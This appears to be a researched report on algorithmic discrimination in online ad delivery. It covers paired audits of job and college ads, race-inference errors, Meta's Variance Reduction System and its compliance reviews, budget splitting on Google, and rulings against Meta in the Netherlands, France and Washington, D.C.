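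The one significant LinkedIn run deserves little weight, because the chance of at least one false alarm in nine tests at 95% confidence is more than a third. The paper also describes this run inconsistently. It says the result went in the opposite direction from what the team expected, but it also says more women saw the jewelry ad, which matches the team's expectation.

Even with millions of viewers, a paired test would miss any skew that affects both ads equally. Suppose a platform showed every driving job to an audience of 80% men. The Domino's and Instacart ads would reach the same share of men, so the audit would find no skew. It would also miss women losing opportunities to higher bids from other advertisers, since those bids affect both ads equally. A null result on LinkedIn therefore does not mean women there see as many job ads as men.

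### For-profit and public colleges

Meta began correcting the delivery of housing ads in January 2023 and extended the correction to job and credit ads later that year, but not to education ads. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied the paired design to education ads and tested for racial differences in delivery. Black students make up 25% of enrollment at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones, and critics have accused for-profit colleges of targeting racial minorities in their recruitment. A model trained on that history might predict that Black users will respond to a for-profit college's ad.

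The researchers looked for four-year colleges with online, part-time programs and at least 5,000 students. To reduce the effect of educational qualifications, they chose colleges that admit about half of their applicants or more.

| For-profit college | Black students | Public university | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
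| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white North Carolina voters, and the team again inferred race from location, running every pair on two mirrored audiences. The ads ran for 24 hours each on $50 budgets between April 2023 and April 2024. They asked Meta for visits to the colleges' websites. At least 1,500 people saw each ad, so a gap of about 3 points was enough for significance. (The threshold for Z was 1.64, lower than in the job study, because the team tested only for skew in the direction it had predicted.)

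With neutral ads that showed only a campus or a logo, the for-profit college's audience had a larger Black share in all six tests. The difference was statistically significant in five. The exception was one of the two runs for American InterContinental and Fort Hays, the pair whose enrollments differ least. The results held after correction for multiple tests.

The team then substituted ads that the colleges had used. Among ads with faces, most from the for-profit colleges showed Black people and most from the public universities showed white people, so the researchers picked one typical ad for each. The gaps widened, from 7 points to 11 in one comparison of Strayer and Colorado State, and all three pairs showed significant skew. These larger gaps reflect both the colleges' choice of picture and Meta's response to it, so the neutral ads better measure what the platform does by itself.

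A further test used ads for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny. Black users made up 52% of the audience for DeVry's ad and 44% of the audience for Colorado State's. All three private universities' ads had a larger share of Black users in their audiences than the public university's ad did, and two of the three differences were significant.

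An extra set of runs shows why the researchers relied on pairs. They inferred viewers' race from their state, using Black voters from Florida and white voters from North Carolina, and then the reverse. The audience for one for-profit college's ad was about 52% Black in one arrangement and 70% in the other, so someone who looked at that ad alone could have reported very different levels of skew depending on the arrangement.

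Imana and colleagues acknowledge that paired colleges can also differ in ways unrelated to selectivity, such as name recognition. They tried to limit these differences by avoiding elite colleges and advertising in a state where none of the colleges in the main test is based. As with the job ads, the audit cannot show whether Black users were more interested in Strayer.

The harm with job ads is seeing too few of them, but the concern with for-profit college ads is that Black users saw too many, because students at these colleges default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. An audit that counted only how many education ads each group saw could make Meta appear to serve Black users well. The researchers argue that Meta may be liable for this outcome even if it was unintended, and a lawsuit in Washington, D.C., now relies on their findings.

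### When auditors have to guess race

These audits depend on voter records that list race, which only a few states publish. Elsewhere, auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to a racial group from their surname and address. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) tested BISG on 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was known, labeling a person Black or white when the probability passed 50%. Of the people labeled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labeled white, 14% were Black.

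The researchers proved that, under their model of delivery, such errors can shrink a skew between paired ads but never create one. If the platform treats everyone alike, the errors affect both ads equally and the measured gap stays at zero. If it favors white users, the group labeled Black includes many white people who also benefit, so the two groups' delivery rates look more alike than they are.

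For example, an auditor might target 15,000 people labeled Black and 15,000 labeled white. A neutral ad reaches 6.5% of everyone, while a skewed ad reaches about 5.7% of Black people and 7.3% of everyone else. At their error rates, only about 7,470 of the 15,000 people labeled Black are Black. The skewed ad reaches 422 of them and 553 people wrongly labeled Black, and the auditor counts all 975 as Black viewers.

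| | Correct labels | BISG labels |
|---|---|---|
| Black share, neutral ad | 50% | 50% |
| Black share, skewed ad | 43.5% | 47.8% |
| Measured gap | 6.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Z (significant above 1.64) | 4.1 | 1.4 |

With BISG labels, the platform passes an audit that would clearly show skew if the labels were correct. A larger audience would help, as would labeling only people whose race BISG predicts with more confidence. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 70% lowers the share of white people among those labeled Black from 47% to 38%, but leaves fewer people to target.

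Imana and colleagues also propose a correction for mislabeled viewers. The auditor measures the labeling error rates on people whose race is known and combines them with the platform's totals to solve for the overall delivery rate and the strength of the skew. From those two numbers, the auditor can estimate how many viewers have the wrong label, adjust the counts, and run the Z test again. In simulations, the corrected test detected skew that the uncorrected test had missed.

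The researchers have not tried the correction on real ads. The correction also treats the error rates as exact, which could make the corrected test's results seem more certain than they are. The proof assumes that delivery responds to people's actual race and not to whatever causes the labeling errors. If a platform favored certain neighborhoods, for example, its choices would be linked to the same addresses that BISG uses, and the errors might no longer shrink the gap.

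### Newer audits and the current systems

Several recent audits of other platforms address different questions. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, examined a state agency's Google Search ads for a website that helps small businesses. Between April and November 2024, the ads consistently went more to users whom Google had labeled male, although the agency wanted an even split. The paired studies lack this kind of evidence from a real campaign. But without a second ad for comparison, the study cannot separate the effects of Google's choices from those of rival bids or differences in who searches for business advice.

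Studies of TikTok vary the user and record which ads appear. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) examines whether TikTok profiles minors for advertising, which EU law restricts. Its December 2025 audit used pairs of test accounts, one registered to a minor and one to a young adult, to isolate the effect of age. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) collected more than 24,000 TikTok ads in two studies to see how a user's behavior and the price of their phone affect which ads they see. Neither design measures who receives a particular job ad. The paired-employer method could test for age skew in job ads, as Imana and colleagues noted in 2021, if an auditor found employers whose staff differ in age and an audience of known ages.

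The 2021 Facebook results predate Meta's correction for job ads, so they do not show how the company delivers such ads now. The closest test of the current system is the 2025 evaluation of that correction by Imana and colleagues. Its experiments compare delivery with and without the correction, according to the accompanying data page, *Research Outputs from External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts* (2025). This comparison can show whether the correction makes audiences more balanced, but only a new run of the original pairs would show whether the Domino's and Instacart ads still reach different proportions of women. LinkedIn's result is just as old, and its small samples would be a reason to repeat that test even if the platform had not changed.

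## Two attempts to correct skewed delivery, on Meta and on Google

HUD's 2019 charge against Facebook ended in a settlement that changed how the platform delivers ads. Facebook asked for a federal court to hear the charge, so HUD passed the case to the Justice Department. The department sued Meta on June 21, 2022, and announced a settlement the same day. According to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* (2022), this was its first case challenging algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint covered Meta's targeting options, its lookalike audiences and the algorithms that choose who sees an ad. Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the act allowed.

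The settlement also required Meta to build a system to narrow the gap between an ad's eligible audience and the people who see it. If the Justice Department had judged the system inadequate, the settlement would have ended and the lawsuit would have gone ahead. Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts bids while an ad is running. Meta first used VRS for housing ads and later voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads. On Google, a state agency tried to correct the skew in its ads by dividing its budget between men and women.

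### How Meta measures the gap

For each group, such as women, VRS compares two shares. Timmaraju and colleagues, the Meta engineers who described the system, define them as follows:

Eligible ratio = all ad impressions received by eligible people in the group ÷ all ad impressions received by eligible people

Delivery ratio = this ad's impressions to the group ÷ all of this ad's impressions

Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

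The eligible ratio counts every ad that people saw on Meta in the previous 30 days, from any advertiser. Variance here means the smallest share of the ad's impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the two ratios to match, not the statistical measure of spread.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are eligible to see an ad for an apartment. Over the past 30 days, the women saw 600 ads each and the men 400 each, so the eligible ratio is 60% women to 40% men. The apartment ad receives 2,000 impressions, of which 900 go to women, so the delivery ratio is 45% women to 55% men. The variance is ½ × (15% + 15%), or 15%, and moving 300 impressions from men to women would bring it to zero. An even split would still have a variance of 10%, because the eligible ratio gives more weight to people who see more ads, and someone who rarely opens Facebook has little effect on it.

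The settlement uses two thresholds, 10% and 5%. If the baseline is half women, a 10% variance means one group gets 60% of the impressions and the other 40%, an impact ratio of 0.67. At 5%, the split is 55% to 45% and the ratio is 0.82, so only the stricter threshold would satisfy the 0.8 rule of thumb from employment practice.

Small groups can lose a much larger share of their impressions. Meta uses four racial categories: Black, Hispanic, white and other. Suppose Black users make up 12% of the baseline and white users 60%, but an ad's impressions are 3% Black and 69% white, with the other two shares unchanged. The variance is 9%, within the 10% threshold, even though Black users received only a quarter of the impressions the baseline implies. Meta also measures gender and race separately, so an ad could have zero variance on both without reaching any Black women, if all the Black users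 who saw it were men.

### Raising and lowering the bid

VRS changes who wins the auction by multiplying the part of an ad's score that depends on the bid. In the earlier example, the job ad lost Ana's ad slot to the shoe ad by 0.06 to 0.09. The bid part of the job ad's score was 0.05 and the quality score was 0.01, so the multiplier needed to draw level with the shoe ad is

(0.09 − 0.01) ÷ 0.05 = 1.6

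With any larger multiplier, Ana sees the job ad.

To decide whose bids to change, Meta counts the ad's impressions by group while the ad runs. It takes gender from users' own profiles and estimates race with BISG, the method based on surnames and addresses. It updates the counts only after each batch of impressions and adds random noise to them. This technique, differential privacy, makes it hard to work out any one person's race from the totals.

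At each ad slot, a neural network called the controller receives a numerical summary of the user's past behavior and the direction of the gap, such as "women are under-served", but not the gap's size. It then decides whether to raise the bid for that user. A separate controller handles race, and if the two disagree, the system doesn't raise the bid.

Meta's engineers trained the controllers without giving them any individual's gender or race. In a simulator, they raised bids at random and recorded a single score for each batch of impressions. If women were under-served, each impression to a woman added one point and each impression to a man subtracted one. Ignoring the noise, a batch of 10 impressions with a score of +4 must have included seven to women and three to men. From many such totals, the controller learned to predict each person's contribution, in effect guessing from behavior whether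 that person belonged to the under-served group.

The multiplier is fixed. The engineers set it high enough to lift a housing ad to the top of past auctions about 40% of the time. They also tested a version in which, when the controller doesn't raise a bid, it lowers the bid by a multiplier small enough to send the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time.

Timmaraju and colleagues tested two versions on live ads for two weeks, one that only raised bids and one that also lowered them. The first cut the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 54% for gender and 30% for race. The second cut it by 76% for gender and 54% for race. The simulator had predicted larger reductions, of 92% and 68% for the second version, partly because it didn't fully reproduce real auctions.

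### The reviewer that Meta proposed and paid

The settlement set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is no higher than a given threshold, so some ads could exceed the thresholds. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023) says that Meta would meet the targets in stages, with some due by the end of 2023. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, reviewed Meta's compliance reports every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department agreed to the choice.

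Guidehouse recalculated Meta's results for January to April in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (June 28, 2024) and found no difference from the figures Meta had reported. It found the same for May to August in its next review, which has the same title.

| Housing ads counted | Variance threshold | Target | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or more impressions | Gender, 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
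| | Gender, 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| | Race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| | Race, 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Gender, 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| | Gender, 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| | Race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| | Race, 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Besides repeating the arithmetic, Guidehouse tested how Meta samples the eligible audience, estimates race and adds noise. It had no data on individual users, so it created an artificial data set and ran it through Meta's process. In the real reporting for the first half of January 2024, it found that a software fault had made some samples of eligible users too small, and that Meta had left out some ads that advertisers had labeled as both housing and another category. The narrowest margin in that period was 1.3 percentage points, for race at the 10% threshold. Guidehouse calculated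 that the two problems together could not have changed the result.

These tests could show that Meta's formulas worked as described, but not that its counts of real impressions were correct. Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer ran no test ads and received no information on costs. The review was a component audit because the reviewer took Meta's totals as given and checked what Meta did with them.

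The race figures also depend on BISG. Guidehouse found that coverage changed with the probability cutoff used to assign a person to a racial group, but it accepted Meta's cutoff of 50% as standard practice. BISG mislabels many people at that cutoff, which tends to make skew look smaller, so true coverage may have been lower than the table shows.

The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports issued between June 2023 and October 2024. Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. A search of the web and the news found no information on whether Meta has kept VRS running since then.

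### What the targets allow

Imana and colleagues identified three weaknesses in the settlement's terms. The first is that it counts impressions, so even accurate figures could miss a poor result. If the baseline is evenly split between men and women, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance. The researchers recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad, instead.

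The coverage targets also count every ad equally, regardless of how many people see it. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race while leaving the 19% of ads with the most impressions uncorrected. The researchers had no data on how many impressions housing ads received, so they used a sample of about 33,000 political ads that ran on Meta in the United States in 2024. The largest 19% of those ads accounted for 78.9% of impressions. At the 5% threshold, where the target is 61%, Meta could exempt the largest 39%, which accounted for 90.3% of impressions in the sample.

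This calculation shows what the terms permit, not what Meta did. Housing ads may also vary less in size than political ads, which would shrink the loophole. Guidehouse's figures give a small reason to doubt that Meta neglected larger ads. Coverage was higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than among all ads with at least 300, so ads with 300 to 1,000 impressions missed the thresholds more often. But an ad with 1,000 impressions is still small, and the published totals don't separate ads with 2,000 impressions from those with 2 million. Imana and colleagues suggest closing the loophole by setting separate targets for ads of different sizes.

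The terms also permit leveling down, which means equalizing outcomes by reducing what the better-off group gets without helping the other group. Suppose an apartment ad would normally reach 800 men and 400 women. Showing it to only 400 men would remove the gap without reaching any more women. This would count as full success because the settlement set no minimum for how many people an ad must reach.

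### The same ad with and without VRS

To test VRS from outside, Imana and colleagues ran identical ads with and without it. They chose ads for things other than housing and labeled one copy of each as housing, which switched VRS on. Real housing ads wouldn't have worked, because Meta requires advertisers to give them that label. The six ads promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The researchers expected Meta to show the hair ad mostly to Black women and the golf ad mostly to white men.

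They ran each ad on three audiences to measure gender and three to measure race, making 36 pairs. Each copy had a budget of $20 for 24 hours and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The two copies in a pair went to separate audiences so that the copies would not bid against each other. Each audience was drawn from lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters balanced by race and gender. Because the audiences were separate, the copies may have faced different rival bidders. That could distort the result for any one pair, but it is unlikely to push most of the 36 in the same direction.

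The researchers could not see the eligible ratio that Meta used, so they estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of all the copies with VRS. This gave 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women. The method is partly circular, since results usually lie close to their own average. If VRS had pushed every ad toward the wrong mix, the estimate would have been wrong in the same way. That is unlikely, because the accounts that Meta matched to the lists were about 43% Black and 45% male, almost the same as the averages.

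Measured against this baseline, the variance for race was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it in all 18 pairs. In 15 of them, VRS brought it below 5%. Gender needed less correction, because 15 of the 18 pairs had a variance below 5% even without VRS.

The housing label may do more than switch on VRS, because Meta also set out to remove some features from its models for housing, job and credit ads. But when the researchers ran the hair ad with job and credit labels, its audience changed much less than it did with the housing label.

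| Label on the hair ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance for the copies labeled as job and credit ads stayed above 10%, so most of the correction seems to come from something Meta does only, or much more strongly, for housing ads. Meta had no legal duty to meet the housing targets in the other categories and may have set looser ones. The test covered one product and three audiences, and the ad did not offer a job. Still, an employer who relied on VRS to balance an ad for warehouse supervisors would have little evidence that it worked as well as it did for housing.

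VRS also raised the cost of reaching people. Across the 36 pairs, the copies with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached was 12.02% higher. Both figures reflect the same effect, because when an ad's budget is fixed, reaching a tenth fewer people raises the cost per person by about 11%.

Without VRS, delivery of the hair ad favored women and Black users, so the correction should have moved impressions toward men and white users. Instead, both men and women lost reach in all three pairs that measured gender. Both racial groups lost reach in one of the three pairs that measured race, and in another, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain for the other. These results come from the paper's revised version, which corrects an error in the original figures for men. They show that VRS can cause leveling down, but six pairs for one product cannot establish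 how often it occurs.

Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta passed the burden of fairness on to advertisers and users. They suggest that Meta could require VRS to keep an ad's total impressions from falling, or change its prices so that the company bears part of that burden.

### Ads that never reach the auction

Changing a bid helps only if the ad is in the auction. Timmaraju and colleagues describe VRS as applying its multiplier just before the auction, after earlier ranking stages have narrowed the field. Meta has documented one of these earlier stages in detail, the Andromeda retrieval system, which handles about a thousand times as many ads as the later stages. To save computing power, Andromeda uses more complex models for the ads Meta considers most valuable. It was still in use in April 2026, when Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) reported that new software had raised Andromeda's processing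 speed on Nvidia chips by more than 60%.

Together, these descriptions imply that VRS cannot restore an ad that retrieval has already dropped for a user. Neither document states this directly or mentions a separate correction at the retrieval stage, though Meta could have added one.

The delivery ratio would still reflect any skew that retrieval caused, because it counts the ad's actual impressions. But VRS could respond only by changing bids for the users who remained. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women are eligible, and retrieval lets the ad through for 4,000 men and 400 women. VRS could balance the impressions by showing the ad once to 2,000 men and five times to each of the 400 women. If the two groups normally see equal numbers of ads, the variance would be zero, even though 4,600 women would have had no chance to see the ad.

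No one has published a test of whether this happens. Retrieval did not prevent VRS from bringing the variance for race below 10% in the 36 pairs, but that figure is based on impressions, not people.

### A separate budget for each group

Budget splitting is a simpler way to balance an ad's audience. The advertiser replaces one campaign with several, each aimed at a different group with its own share of the budget. Imana and colleagues divided $20 equally among four campaigns, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used VRS, again in 36 tests with the same six ads.

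In most of the tests, splitting the budget reached more Black users, more white users, more men and more women than VRS did, so it cost less per person reached. Advertisers who split the budget can also see how much they spend on each group, whereas Meta doesn't report VRS's adjustments. The researchers don't present splitting as a complete solution, because equal budgets may not buy equal audiences, but they argue that its results show VRS is a poor way to meet the settlement's goals.

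Most advertisers who need the remedy can't use it themselves. Meta bars employers and landlords from targeting by gender, which stopped Lambrecht and Tucker from running separate job ads for men and women. Advertisers also may not know the race of the people they target, and the number of campaigns grows quickly as they add more characteristics. Imana and colleagues propose that Meta split the budget for the advertiser, using the estimates of race it already uses for VRS. Meta already offers tools that divide an advertiser's budget automatically for other purposes.

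### A state agency's search ads

Corpus and Koenecke tested budget splitting in the state agency's Google Search campaign for small-business owners. The agency could target by gender because its ads did not offer jobs, housing or credit. Women own only 39% of US businesses, and the agency did not want its ads to widen the gap.

The agency's marketing contractor had set up two versions of the campaign, each with a daily budget of about $65. They differed only in whether Google's automated bidding was set to maximize clicks on the ad or conversions, which here meant a further click on one of the website's resources. Over 31 weeks, men made up 55.0% of the impressions for the click version and 48.6% for the conversion version. Men were more likely than women to click on the ad, while women were slightly more likely to go on to use the website. The researchers suggest this may have caused the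 difference in impressions, but they could not see inside Google's system to confirm it.

Those percentages leave out people whose gender Google had not inferred. Google labels users male, female or unknown, so an advertiser who targets only the male and female groups excludes everyone in the unknown group. Earlier research suggests that these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so excluding them could defeat the purpose of a public information campaign. Google doesn't let advertisers target unknown users alone, but advertisers can include them with either men or women.

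For six weeks in January and February 2025, Corpus and Koenecke alternated between two pairs of campaigns on different days and at different times. In the first pair, one campaign targeted women and the other targeted men and users of unknown gender. In the second, one targeted men and the other targeted women and users of unknown gender. Each campaign received half the budget. The table shows men's share of impressions among users of known gender, with 99% confidence intervals in parentheses.

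| Version | Original campaign | Split, men or women only | Split, with unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% (54.8–55.4) | 52.2% (51.0–53.4) | 54.7% (53.3–56.1) |
| Conversions | 48.6% (48.0–49.1) | 52.6% (50.8–54.3) | 49.4% (47.8–51.1) |

Targeting only men and women clearly reduced the skew in the click version but did not remove it. In the conversion version, it over-corrected, turning an audience with slightly too few men into one with too many. With unknown users included, both results moved toward 50%, but their confidence intervals overlap those of the original campaigns, so the change could be due to chance. At the original click campaign's scale, the split without unknown users would have shown the ad to over 4,000 more women, and the split with them to about 400 more.

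Corpus and Koenecke call the split with unknown users a useful middle ground, but their results support this better for cost than for balance. Seasonal differences could also explain some of the changes, because the original campaign ran from April to November. A longer test that ran both versions at the same time would give a clearer answer.

The measure of skew compares only men and women, so it favors the split that leaves out users of unknown gender. A campaign can score well without showing the ad to any of them. To check how much the missing labels mattered, the researchers simulated different proportions of men among the unknown users. Under most of their assumptions, the split that included unknown users still came closer to an even audience than the original click campaign did. If the unknown group was 58% male, an estimate from a web-traffic company, the skew toward men was larger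 than it appeared from the labeled users alone.

Women cost more to reach, so equal budgets did not produce equal audiences. In the click version's single-gender campaigns, men accounted for 49.9% of spending but 52.2% of impressions, which implies that an impression to a woman cost about 10% more. Reaching an even audience would have required spending about 52% of the budget on women and updating that share regularly as prices changed. Bid limits can make this problem worse. For example, Google's advertising grants for nonprofits cap bids at $2 per click, which could shut out groups that cost more to reach.

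Splitting the budget also raised the overall cost. The original campaign cost the least per thousand impressions, the single-gender campaigns cost the most, and those that included unknown users fell in between. On Meta, splitting was cheaper than VRS, but Corpus and Koenecke compared splitting with an uncorrected campaign, so the two findings are consistent. An agency that splits a fixed budget would reach fewer people in total, and the researchers suggest that it also consider offline outreach.

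The agency had trouble even measuring the skew, because the contractor owned the campaign data and supplied it only on request. The agency has since written a standard format for the data it will require from future contractors.

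## Rulings on ad delivery in the Netherlands, France and Washington, D.C.

Employers may be held responsible for ad delivery they do not control. In guidance for employers, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) warns that algorithms can discriminate by accident and that the employer is then responsible. AlgorithmWatch raised a similar risk after its European ad tests, because platforms choose who sees an ad without the advertiser's knowledge.

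Almost every Dutch employer runs this risk. *Onderzoek onder werkgevers naar werving- en selectie-algoritmes*, a survey for the Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), found that 96% of employers advertised vacancies through platforms such as LinkedIn, while only 12% used algorithms themselves to select applicants. Employers hardly ever checked these systems for fairness.

In 2025, two European equality bodies and a court in Washington, D.C., considered whether Meta could be held responsible for delivery.

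### The Dutch ruling: a duty to monitor

The European cases began with Global Witness, a campaign group based in England. In 2022 and 2023 it posted ads for real jobs on Facebook in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of the viewers of ads for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the viewers for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher. The Dutch complaint cited larger gaps. *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, published by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, reports that the audience was 96% men for mechanic jobs and 97% women for receptionist jobs.

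Unequal numbers of men and women on Facebook could not explain these results, because men dominated one audience and women the other. But Global Witness compared ads for different kinds of work, as Ali and colleagues had in 2019, so its tests could not rule out differences in interests or qualifications as a cause.

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organization, took the results to the Institute. Their complaint was one of four that followed the tests, according to a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KVIA. On February 18, 2025, the Institute found that Meta Platforms Ireland, which manages Facebook's ads in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender when showing job ads to Dutch users.

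*The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, summarizes the Institute's reasoning. The Institute first decided that offering job ads on Facebook is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must provide it without discriminating. It then accepted that Global Witness's research created a presumption of discrimination. Meta therefore had to disprove discrimination, and the Institute found that it had not.

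Meta acknowledged that its algorithm can use data on gender. According to MediaLaws, Meta did not refute the concern that using this data could promote stereotyping. The algorithm also learns from users' clicks, so it can reinforce existing patterns if nobody monitors it.

Under the Institute's guidance, discrimination is direct when an algorithm selects people by a protected characteristic, such as gender, and indirect when it selects them by a criterion that seems innocent. The Institute found indirect discrimination, although Meta's acknowledgment might suggest the direct kind. A finding of indirect discrimination depends on the practice's effects, so the complainants did not need to prove how much weight the algorithm gave to gender.

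The Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to investigate how much stereotyping occurs in its advertising algorithm and take measures to neutralize it. Meta had not shown that it met this duty. On this reasoning, a platform cannot defend itself by saying it never measured who saw its job ads.

A Meta spokesperson quoted by MediaLaws cited the company's ban on gender targeting. That ban would not meet the duty either, because the Dutch complaint concerned ad delivery.

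The Institute's ruling is an opinion, and the Institute cannot fine a company or force it to comply. After the ruling, the complainants were considering their next steps and open to working with Meta on a fairer system.

### The French decision: lost opportunities for both sexes

In France, the women's organizations Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, which worked with Global Witness, complained to the Défenseur des droits, an independent public authority that handles discrimination cases. The authority ruled against Meta on October 10, 2025, as Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported the following month. According to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, the authority found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender".

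The Défenseur des droits explained its reasoning in its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), which describes the case without naming Facebook. In the complainants' tests, women made up 94% of the audience for a childcare job ad, and men 85% of the audience for a pilot job ad. French law defines indirect discrimination as a practice that appears neutral but is likely to put some people at a particular disadvantage compared with others, so statistics can help prove it. The authority decided that the test results, together with earlier studies of algorithmic discrimination, created a presumption of indirect sex discrimination.

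It counted the skew as a disadvantage for both sexes. Men were less likely to see ads for childcare work, and women were less likely to see ads for pilot jobs. Women could be further disadvantaged if the jobs shown mainly to men paid more. Under this reasoning, a platform cannot offset one skewed ad with another. Suppose Facebook showed a childcare ad to 100 women and a pilot ad to 100 men. An audit that counted only the total number of job ads shown to each sex would show equal treatment, although nobody had seen both ads.

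The complainants' figures on who saw each of Facebook's job ads were enough for the authority to reach the presumption, so it did not need to inspect Facebook's algorithm. In another 2025 case, by contrast, it had a research team analyze the algorithms of a French platform that pays people for small online tasks. The team found that opaque ratings could make workers lose points and therefore income.

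The Défenseur des droits recommended that the platform take any measures needed within three months to ensure job ads were not discriminatory. As the annual report describes it, the recommendation sets no numerical target, unlike the US housing settlement, so Meta would have to decide what counts as a sufficient correction. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* names Meta Ireland and Facebook France as the companies that had to report back. Meta rejected the decision on November 4, 2025. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a spokesperson said, according to HRD.

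The French decision is not binding. If a company ignores a recommendation, the authority can order it to act by a set date. If the company ignores that order too, the authority can name it in a special report published in the official gazette. The authority can also submit its analysis to a court if someone sues. Its annual report came out in April 2026, after the three months had passed, but the account of the case ends with the recommendation and mentions no reply from the platform.

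### The D.C. lawsuit over college ads

On February 11, 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights nonprofit, sued Meta in the local trial court in Washington, D.C. It alleged that Meta disproportionately steers for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. Its main evidence was Imana and colleagues' study of paired college ads.

The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025) makes two discrimination claims about ad delivery. The first is that Meta chooses who sees an ad partly by race, or by traits that stand in for race. The second, a disparate impact claim, is that even a neutral delivery system breaks the law if it disproportionately harms Black users.

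The center also accuses Meta of deceiving users by telling them that it chooses ads for their relevance and value, when race plays a part. It cites a January 2023 report in which Meta acknowledged that its models might misjudge a group's interest in some ads and so deliver too many or too few. The center argues that Meta had shown no intention of extending its changes for housing, job and credit ads to education ads.

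On July 24, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia denied Meta's request to dismiss the case in the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. Meta's first argument was that the center could not sue because it had not identified a specific consumer or class of consumers with a claim. The judge disagreed, ruling that District law lets public interest organizations sue on behalf of consumers and that Black Facebook and Instagram users in the District were a sufficiently defined class.

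Meta then argued that the judge should apply a narrow rule on discriminatory ads instead of the District's general ban on discrimination in services. The narrow rule forbids publishing an ad that indicates a business will unlawfully refuse to serve someone. The judge found that this rule did not apply because the center had not alleged that any ad contained such a message. A college ad with unobjectionable words and pictures can still be delivered to a skewed audience, which a rule about ad content does not address.

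Meta also argued that the center had not alleged intentional discrimination or an unjustified disparate impact. To claim disparate impact, a plaintiff must identify the specific practice that causes the disparity. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia held that the center had done this by linking Meta's delivery algorithm to a higher likelihood that Black users would see certain ads.

Under this rule, a plaintiff challenging a system with several stages must identify the stage responsible. If figures showed only that Black users saw fewer public college ads, the cause could be the colleges' targeting, rival bids or Meta's predictions. The center argues that the paired design of the college-ad study rules out the first two.

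On the deception claim, Meta argued that the center had not identified any misrepresentations and that Meta's statements were not misleading as a matter of law. The judge found that the center had identified several misrepresentations, including Meta's statements that it matches ads to users by relevance. District law does not require proof that anyone was misled.

### Why Section 230 did not end the case

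Finally, Meta invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, arguing that the lawsuit sought to hold it liable as the publisher of ads that colleges had supplied.

Judge Williams followed a 2024 decision by another judge of the same court, who had limited the protection to harms that originate in particular third-party content. The center objected to Meta's decisions about who saw the colleges' ads, not to the content of the ads. If Meta had shown the same ads evenly to Black and white users, the alleged steering would have disappeared.

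The judge also considered the possible reply that Meta could not have steered any ads if the colleges had not supplied them. She found this connection was not enough for immunity. Otherwise, a platform could claim protection for almost anything it did with other people's content.

The judge decided only that Section 230 did not justify dismissing the case at that point. Her ruling does not settle the question for other courts. She noted that neither the US Supreme Court nor the District's highest court had ruled on the merits of a dispute over this part of the Section 230 test.

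### Who had to prove what

When Global Witness complained about Facebook's job ads in the United Kingdom, a company spokesperson told it that the delivery system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most, according to Global Witness. The job-ad experiments could not rule out that explanation, so the outcome of a case can depend on who has to prove the cause.

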